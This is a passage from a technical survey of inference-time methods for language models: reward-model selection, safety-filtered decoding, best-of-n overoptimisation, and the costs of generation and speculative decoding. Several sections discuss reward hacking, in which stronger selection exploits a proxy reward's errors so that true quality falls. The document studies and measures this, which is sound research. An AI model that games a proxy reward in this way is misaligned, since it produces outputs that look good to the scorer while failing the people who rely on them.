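Confidence lowers the loss slightly when the prediction is right and raises it sharply when the prediction is wrong. A second loss term penalises a high $\kappa$ when $\mu$ differs from the observed rate. The training program blocks this term from changing $\mu$, because $\mu$ would otherwise drift back towards fitting the noisy rate.

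Li and colleagues used BetaPRM, a process reward model, to choose among 16 solutions on four visual mathematics benchmarks. Across four underlying networks, it raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard process reward model. It was about as good as the standard model at finding incorrect steps.

They also used the reliability estimate while solutions were still in progress. The program generates a first batch of solutions and stops if the best one leads by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise, it takes a strong competing solution, cuts it before a step that looks weak or uncertain, and writes new continuations from there. Compared with generating all 16 solutions from scratch, this used 17 to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points in all eight tests. The gain is small on some benchmarks. The OlympiadBench scores imply about 150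 problems, so a 1.3-point gain there means two more problems solved.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the learned $\kappa$. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the simpler estimate $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, accuracy on MathVision fell from 26.0% to 22.4% with one network and from 26.7% to 24.7% with the other. But the simpler version also replaced BetaPRM with the standard process reward model, so the scores changed as well as the uncertainty estimate.

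### Filtering tokens instead of reweighting them

Tilting by a safety score changes the probabilities at every token where the candidates' scores differ, even if the base model would have written a safe response anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, only remove tokens whose score falls below a threshold $c$:

$$\pi_c(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[U(s,v) \ge c]$$

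The score is the probability that the base model will finish with a safe response. The filter removes every low-scoring token and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, which is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that excludes those tokens. If the scores are exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model for every prompt.

Exact scores also limit how often the filter interferes with safe responses. Suppose the base model answers a prompt 1,000 times, 900 of them safely, and the threshold is 0.3. Among the responses whose score ever drops below 0.3, fewer than three in ten turn out to be safe. There are only 100 unsafe responses in total, so the filter can affect at most 43 safe ones, or 4.8% of the 900. In general, the share is at most

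$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability of answering the prompt safely. A learned score can break this bound, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with a separate set of safe responses. The rate of needless interventions then closely followed the chosen level.

Their scorer is a small network that reads the base model's hidden states and learns from safe-or-unsafe labels assigned by Llama-3.1-8B. At each step, the program draws several tokens from the base model and keeps the first that passes the threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. They tested the filter on three base models of moderate size and compared it with controlled decoding, ARGS and cascade reward sampling, all using the same learned score. At a given level of safety, the filter's responses stayed closest to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness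 was similar to or somewhat better than the other methods'.

A hard threshold may also reduce how much errors accumulate over a response, because an error in the score matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores at every step. The table gives the share of harmless responses, with standard errors of about two percentage points. The highest noise level was twice the normal variation of the scores.

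| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, highest noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. This is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks, because controlled decoding ran at $\beta = 5$, the weakest setting in the study. With scores between 0 and 1, that setting could raise the odds of a certainly safe token over a certainly unsafe one by a factor of at most 1.22. A stronger setting might have been safer without noise but more sensitive to noise. The scorer had also been trained to predict the verdicts of the same Llama model that judged the results.

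### Using a scorer with another base model

A developer who replaces the base model generally can't keep the old scorer and still follow the exact rule, because a prefix's value depends on which model completes it. In the two-token example, suppose a stronger base model writes a second b half the time instead of one time in ten. The average weight after b rises from 2.5 to 8.5, and the exact rule should write bb with probability 0.80. With the old score for the first token, the probability is only 0.59, because that score undervalues starting with b, which the stronger model is more likely to finish well.

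The studies differ in how far they tested such a change:

| Scorer | Source of the training target | Other base models in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented decoding | Human labels on online comments | LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters |
| Controlled decoding (CD-Q) | Base model's probabilities and a reward model | Larger PaLM 2 models, and one trained with DPO |
| FaRMA | Preference pairs | None |
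| GenARM | Preference pairs | 13 and 70 billion parameters (Tulu 2), 65 billion (Alpaca) |
| BetaPRM | Success counts from sampled completions | None |
| Value-filtered decoding | Labelled responses and the base model's hidden states | None |

Deng and Raffel used the same GPT-2 Small scorer on LLaMA and reported much lower toxicity with similar fluency and diversity. The scorer's training target did not depend on GPT-2 Large's completions, and toxic wording is much the same whichever model writes it.

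The success of controlled decoding is more surprising, because its target is specific to one base model. Mudgal and colleagues moved the CD-Q scorer from PaLM 2-XXS to PaLM 2-S for the length task and to PaLM 2-XS for dialogue, without retraining it. Blockwise selection performed about as well as best-of-n in both cases, although it had done worse than best-of-n on dialogue with the original model. Blockwise selection also worked on a version of the base model trained with DPO. At a KL divergence of about 5 nats, this combination needed 8 candidates per block to reach roughly the same win rate as the original model with 32. Blockwise selection uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if a new base model raises or lowers all of them together.

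GenARM reports the largest test on general instructions. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer and used it to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. At every size, this guidance beat best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On the largest model, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and a version trained with DPO. The score contains no term for the base model, so using the scorer with a different base model adds no mismatch beyond the one it already has. But the scorer and the base model must divide text into the same tokens, which largely limits this kind of transfer to one model family. FaRMA's output has the same restriction.

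Value-filtered decoding depends even more on its base model, because its scorer takes that model's hidden states as input. A new base model therefore requires a new scorer, but the scorer is a small network that takes little compute to train.

The successful transfers all concern toxicity, length or general response quality, where models from the same family often continue a text in similar ways. Transfer is harder for reasoning, because a stronger model can solve a problem from an opening that a weaker one would fail to finish. Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on four networks, but a single model, InternVL2.5-8B, wrote all the candidate solutions. The reliability estimate would not necessarily reveal a mismatch between models, since $\kappa$ describes uncertainty about the success rate of the model that produced the training labels.

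## Experiments: choosing among n finished responses

The proofs allow the true quality of a best-of-n response to rise or fall as $n$ grows. Only experiments can show which happens with real reward models, and at what $n$.

### Verifiers for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems for only two passes, because further passes made the sampled answers too similar. This lowered the chance that at least one of 100 samples was correct, even though the accuracy of single answers kept improving.

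The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For each test problem, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions and the program returned the one with the highest verifier score.

With the full training set, two 6-billion-parameter models used in this way slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. With small training sets the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised the correct answers before it learned what correct reasoning looks like.

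Cobbe and colleagues also compared two ways to train the verifier. The solution-level verifier made a single prediction after the last token, while the token-level verifier made one after every token, always with the final label as its target. Prediction from a prefix is harder and noisier, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, but it ended up more accurate at choosing finished solutions. The solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions lead the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout the solution instead of memorising final answers.

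In another of their experiments, the solution-level verifier reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. Much of the benefit of token-level training may therefore come from reduced overfitting rather than from any special information in the prefixes.

The accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter models rose with the number of samples up to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear as the number of samples grows. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions improved the results. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. The top score is less reliable in a larger sample, which is also the reason for the proposal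 to return a random response from the top $1/M$.

When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models, a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. They infer that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. This could explain a fall in accuracy at large $n$, since a wrong solution can share those cues.

### A large reward model as the true standard

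A program can check answers to school mathematics, but measuring the true quality of open-ended responses at many values of $n$ would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Best-of-$n$ then selected the response with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored that response.

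The gold score rose with $n$ and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with a curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. They computed this divergence with the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the base model's average gold score is zero, the curve is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The term $ad$ is the improvement from selection, and $bd^2$ is the loss from overoptimisation. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL divergence.

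With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve gives these values:

| $n$ | KL formula (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The peak is broad because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In this example, drawing seven times the optimal number of samples reduces the gain by 5%. The decline is also much slower than in the worst case covered by the proofs, where the loss can grow like $\sqrt{n}$.

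Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it predicted the gold scores well up to $n = 60{,}000$. This makes the formula more credible than one fitted to all the data at once, but it still describes empirical results from only one set-up.

For reinforcement learning with PPO, a different curve fitted better:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

This curve returns to zero at $e$ times the $d$ of its peak, which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. It can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more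 alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the comparison to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4 win rates. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact formula.

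Larger proxies allowed a higher peak with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and the loss term shrank as the proxy grew. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy and let only $b$ vary.

More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the proxies a lot, but making four passes through the same data instead of one did not help. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

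The size of the base model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These results measure how much a proxy differs from another reward model, not from human judgment. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be strongly correlated, which would make a proxy look safer than it is. They also note that human labels can differ from what people really want, a source of error that a synthetic standard leaves out.

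### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Choosing from more responses with an imperfect reward model doesn't necessarily lower quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any advantage in proxy score is true quality and half is noise. Best-of-100 has an average proxy score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. Best-of-10,000 raises these to 5.4 and 2.7, so true quality still improves, but by only about half as much as the proxy score.

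Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the selected responses are unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers far longer than any reader would want.

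A short formula connects the two cases. Let $u$ be a response's rank, the share of base responses with a lower proxy score, and let $g(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at that rank. Without ties, the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$, so its mean true quality is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, $f(n)$ approaches $g(1)$, the quality of the responses with the highest scores. With independent normal noise, $g$ increases over the whole range of scores. If $g$ instead decreases near the highest scores, quality falls at large $n$, even if the proxy ranks most responses well. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs can easily fail to reveal this, because few pairs contain a response from the top thousandth.

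Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that best-of-n can produce only these patterns if the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

This claim is too broad. Suppose a response is good if its rank is between 0.4 and 0.8 or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. A single response is then good 40% of the time, best-of-2 48%, best-of-20 only 3%, and best-of-1,000 63%, so quality rises, falls and rises again as $n$ grows. The theorem's conclusion holds if $g$ changes direction at most once, which may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models. Gao and colleagues saw only one peak, but a developer who finds a peak at a small $n$ can't be certain it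 is the only one.

### Step scores for finished solutions

A better scorer can delay this decline. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels for individual steps produce a better scorer, using the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. A fine-tuned GPT-4 model wrote the solutions, and the scorers only chose among the finished ones.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was correct, and its prediction at the last token served as the score. The process reward model was trained on about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. It predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step can keep a solution from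 being chosen. The product also favours short solutions, since 40 steps at 0.99 give a score of only 0.67.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote on the final answer at every sample size, and its lead grew with $n$. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than voting.

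The results were similar on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. The table gives the share of problems solved with 100 samples each.

| Examination | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
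| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had different training sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The process reward model learned from human labels on mostly convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from a larger, random set. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models. The large process reward model replaced the human annotators, and every small scorer trained on the same solutions. Some scorers learned from a label for each step up to the first mistake, some from only the large model's label for the whole solution, and some from only the result of checking the final answer.

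Scorers trained on step labels made the best choices among 500 solutions at every training set size. Those trained on the large model's judgment of the whole solution came next, and those trained on a final-answer check came last. The final-answer check did worse than the large model's judgment because it marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Step labels did better still because they identify where the mistake is. With a single label on a wrong ten-step solution, the scorer has to infer which step caused the failure.

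Step-level training can thus help even when the scorer scores only finished responses. The benefit may depend on how difficult the task is, since Lightman and colleagues cite an earlier study of school mathematics in which both kinds of label led to similar final performance. Lightman and colleagues also trained their smaller scorers on labels from another scorer instead of from people, and those labels may have been unusually easy to imitate.

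### Verifiers that write before they score

The verifiers of Cobbe and Lightman process a solution in one pass. A generative reward model, or judge, can write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, for instance by redoing the arithmetic. This gives the network more computation and lets it use written intermediate results that a single pass would have to compute internally.

Sampling several critiques and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes. If each critique gives the right verdict 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But critiques from one model often share the same errors. If the verifier misreads the problem every time, more critiques make the wrong verdict look more certain.

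In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) group such judges with learned reward models, as proxies whose reliability depends on their training and on how a developer uses them. They cite earlier evidence that language model judges favour longer answers and answers in particular positions in the prompt. Best-of-$n$ can exploit these biases like any other scoring error. If a judge prefers long answers, it will select longer ones as $n$ grows, even if it explains its choices carefully. Swapping the order of two answers can expose a position bias, but the preference for length needs a separate correction.

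A written critique is most promising when the verifier can establish something definite, such as an arithmetic error. For a question of taste, the critique may only justify the score the same network would have given in one pass.

### Tuning the strength of selection

If true quality peaks as selection gets stronger, a developer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses responses with both a proxy score and a true score to find the strength of selection that gives the highest true quality. It chooses $n$ for best-of-n, and $\beta$ at a fixed $n$ for soft best-of-n, the randomised version.

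They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result. At $\mu = 3$ it draws four responses on average, but only one response about 5% of the time. Averaging the density $n u^{n-1}$ over the random $n$ gives

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The exponential makes best-of-Poisson very close to a tilted distribution whose reward is the rank $u$. At equal mean reward, the KL divergences of the two from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. This result assumes proxy scores uniform between 0 and 1. For other scores, best-of-Poisson still approximates tilting by rank, which can differ greatly from tilting by score.

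Best-of-Poisson alone doesn't prevent overoptimisation, because a large $\mu$ still selects the highest-scoring responses. But $\mu$ can take any value, so a developer can set the strength of selection more finely than with a whole number $n$. According to Khalaf and colleagues, tuned selection gave a better trade-off between true reward and drift than ordinary best-of-n, with little extra computation. The improvement depends on having true scores for a sample of prompts similar to those the system will later receive.

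### A different rule for each prompt

One setting for all prompts may be too cautious for some and too aggressive for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule according to the proxy scores of the samples for each prompt. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the program picks a response with probability proportional to

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{r}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

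As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $\exp(r/\beta)$, the weight in soft best-of-n. At $\alpha = 2$ it is linear in the score, as in inference-time pessimism. When $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential rule is 148 times as likely to choose a response that scores 1 as one that scores 0.5. The ratio is 2.9 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 under the linear rule.

To choose $\alpha$, the program looks at how closely the top scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. It takes the $K$ highest scores, with $K$ about $\sqrt{n}$, and computes the Hill estimate

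$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ is a constant, usually the median estimate across prompts. Suppose the five highest of 16 scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90. With $K = 4$, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.86, and $\kappa_0 = 0.1$ gives $\alpha = 1.90$, close to the cautious linear rule. If the five scores are 0.40, 0.38, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.35, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.04 and $\alpha$ is 1.30, so selection is more aggressive.

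The argument for this rule is based on a tradeoff between the expected gain in proxy score and the harm from scoring errors. Only aggressive selection is likely to return a high-scoring response when such responses are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score near the maximum, and their bound on the loss supports cautious selection in that case.

The experiments tested Best-of-Tails with three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, using up to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically peaked and then fell. Inference-time pessimism avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually kept more of the improvement without the later loss, though its advantage depended on the pair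 of base model and reward model. It beat every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and one of the reward models, but only matched best-of-n on the multiple-choice questions with a Llama pair, and only matched pessimism on GSM8K with a Gemma pair. In a test on open-ended instructions, where another reward model supplied the true score, best-of-n and soft best-of-n again overoptimised and Best-of-Tails did not.

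The method needs no true scores when it answers a prompt, which is a practical advantage over tuning on labelled examples. But the shape of the proxy scores does not directly show whether they are correct. Many scores near the maximum could mean that the reward model is easy to exploit, or that the problem is easy and most of the solutions are right. Caution does little harm in the second case, which may be why the rule works. The estimate also depends on how a developer scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural maximum. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate is noisy below about 50 samples and that their formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic.

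### Combining several scorers

Instead of selecting less aggressively, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change what the program selects on. Their method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), gives each of $n$ candidates a weighted sum of scores:

$$(\omega_1 - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \sum_{i=2}^{m}\omega_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Each $s_i$ is either a reward model's score or the log-probability from another language model. A weight $\omega_1$ above 1 favours responses with high probability under the base model, which can counteract a reward model's tendency to score strange responses highly. This weighting is the "temper" of the title, and the reward supplies the "tilt". The $-1$ is there because the candidates already come from the base model. The program either draws a candidate from a softmax over the sums or takes the one with the highest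 sum.

The weights come from gradient ascent on a small set of prompts with known true rewards, and they can be negative. Wang and colleagues paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. As the reward model got worse, the calibrated rule gave it less weight. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing, the best weight was negative because the answer the reward model scored highest was probably wrong. A restricted version, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially HedgeTune, set the weight to zero there and matched the base model's accuracy.

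This is a good test of how the method handles an unreliable scorer, but not of overoptimisation at large $n$. The questions had at most five possible answers, so increasing $n$ couldn't turn up rare responses that the reward model scores too highly.

A second experiment used 200 GSM8K problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column shows results for the most accurate of several simple scores.

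| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best-of-n | SLOP, random draw | SLOP, highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Choosing the solution with the highest sum gained 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points over best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Much of the useful signal came from Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma wrote the solutions, for example, Phi's weight was 33.9 and Gemma's was about zero. A single solution from Phi was right more often than the best selection from any of the other three models, so a developer who can run Phi as a scorer would usually get better results by having it write the answer.

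A simple model from the same study shows when more scorers help. Suppose $m$ equally good scorers have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, each pair of errors has correlation $\eta$, and the average margin in favour of the right answer is 1. The accuracy of the combined verdict is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,\big(1+\eta(m-1)\big)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\sigma_0 = 2$, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Four scorers with independent errors are right 84% of the time, but four with a correlation of 0.5 only 74%, and no number of them can exceed 76%. This limit applies to repeated critiques from a single verifier as well as to reward models trained on similar data.

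Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are narrow. The method, like HedgeTune, needs true rewards for calibration, so it suits tasks with checkable answers better than open-ended ones.

### The gap to the best response in the sample

A weak result from best-of-n can mean that the base model wrote no good response, or that the reward model failed to pick a good one. Hariri and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, by comparing selection rules on the same set of candidates. They released about 1.4 million sampled attempts at mathematics and graduate-level knowledge questions, which others can use for such comparisons.

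If the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent solutions is correct with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. This is the highest accuracy any selection rule can reach, and it never falls as $n$ grows. When Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy drop beyond 400 samples, the larger sets were at least as likely to include a correct solution, so the verifier must have picked an incorrect solution more often when a correct one was available.

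Voting can leave an even larger gap. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Among 1,000 samples the right answer is practically certain to appear, but a majority vote will almost never choose it.

When two selection rules choose from the same candidates, the difference in their accuracy is a lower limit on how far the worse rule falls short of perfect selection, because every problem that the better rule solves must have a correct response in the sample. In the examinations that Lightman and colleagues used, the process reward model chose a correct response for 72.9% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 63.8%, so the outcome reward model fell at least 9 percentage points short of perfect selection. Majority voting fell at least 11 points short. By the same reasoning, the best-of-n baseline for Gemma-3-1B on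 GSM8K fell at least 3.4 points short. The true gaps are probably larger, since the better rule also misses some correct responses.

### Exact checkers

An exact checker accepts every correct response and rejects every incorrect one, so selection succeeds whenever at least one of the $n$ responses is correct. The accuracy is then exactly $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that a single response is correct. More samples can only help, because there is no proxy error to exploit. A formal proof checker comes close to this for the statement it is given.

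Many automatic checks are less complete. A test suite may accept a program that fails on an untested input, and Hariri and colleagues warn that a larger sample gives such false positives more chances to appear. Suppose the base model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept 0.2% of the incorrect ones. If the selection rule returns a random program that passes, its accuracy is as follows:

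| $n$ | Exact checker | Incomplete tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 33.4% |

With incomplete tests, accuracy levels off at one third, the share of passing programs that are correct. It doesn't fall, because the rule treats all passing programs alike rather than favouring the most misleading one. Ranking the passing programs with a learned reward model can bring overoptimisation back. With an exact checker, every passing program is correct, so the same ranking can only affect secondary qualities such as readability.

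Checking a final answer verifies only that answer, so it accepts a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. This is why labels from such checks produced the weakest scorers in the controlled experiment of Lightman and colleagues. These checks also require knowing the right answer in advance, which is possible for a benchmark but not for a question whose answer nobody yet knows.

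## Measurements: the cost of generating and of scoring

Every method so far uses extra computation to improve a response, either by writing more candidates or by scoring more text. Writing text takes much longer than scoring it, because a language model needs 1,000 successive passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a reward model of the same size can process them all in one pass.

### Why reading is faster than writing

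The arithmetic per token is nearly the same in both cases. Rashid and colleagues estimate it as

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context and $d$ is the length of the network's internal vectors. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second comes from attention. For a model like Llama-2-7b, with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, it adds only 2% at 1,000 tokens of context.

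The difference in speed comes from memory. In every pass, the graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch all the weights from its memory, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An NVIDIA A100 can fetch roughly 2 terabytes per second and perform roughly 300 trillion operations per second. At those rates, fetching the weights takes 7 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the pass.

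Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 of these passes, or 7 seconds. Reading 1,000 tokens takes one pass, and the arithmetic takes 47 milliseconds, about 150 times less. Real programs are slower than these limits, but reading is still much faster than writing.

Because of the idle capacity, generating several responses at once takes little extra time, since one fetch of the weights serves the whole batch. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 150 tokens per pass. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) measured the effect of batching on an A100 with prompts and responses of 128 tokens each. Tokens generated per second scaled well up to a batch of 16 responses. Batching helped less with prompts of about 2,000 tokens.

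### The key-value cache

Longer prompts reduce the benefit because the GPU also has to fetch stored results for the earlier text. In each attention layer, every token has a key vector, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value vector, which holds the information they take from it. Under a causal mask, these vectors never change as the text grows, so the program can store them in a key-value cache and process only the newest token in each pass. Without the cache, writing 1,000 tokens would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens.

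The program fills the cache for the prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then generates tokens one at a time in a slow phase called decoding. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, the cache takes about 0.5 megabytes per token. Ten responses of 1,000 tokens each need 5.2 gigabytes, which adds at most 2.6 milliseconds to each pass.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses fast reading to speed up writing. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model reads them all in one pass, which gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. Let $q(v)$ be the draft model's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ the large model's. Working from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token with probability

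$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right\}$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max\{0,\, p(v) - q(v)\}$.

The result follows the large model's distribution exactly. Suppose the large model gives *a* and *b* probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the draft model gives each 0.5. The program always accepts a drafted *a*, and it accepts a drafted *b* 80% of the time. It rejects the other 20% of drafted *b*'s, which are a tenth of all cases, and always replaces them with *a*, raising the probability of *a* from 0.5 to 0.6.

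If the large model accepts each of four drafted tokens with probability 0.8, each of its passes yields 3.36 tokens on average. This count includes one token from the large model itself, which replaces the first rejected token or follows the fourth if all are accepted. With a draft model 20 times smaller, four draft passes take about a fifth as long as one pass of the large model, so generation is about 2.8 times faster. But the large model also processes drafted tokens that are then discarded, so the gain shrinks when a large batch already keeps the GPU busy.

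Best-of-n can use speculative decoding without changes, since the distribution of the candidates stays the same. Token-by-token steering is more complicated because $p$ must be the steered probability, which depends on reward scores at every drafted position. FaRMA and GenARM can supply these scores in one pass because their scorers output a number for every possible next token. ARGS would have to score each candidate token at each position separately.

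### The arithmetic of steering

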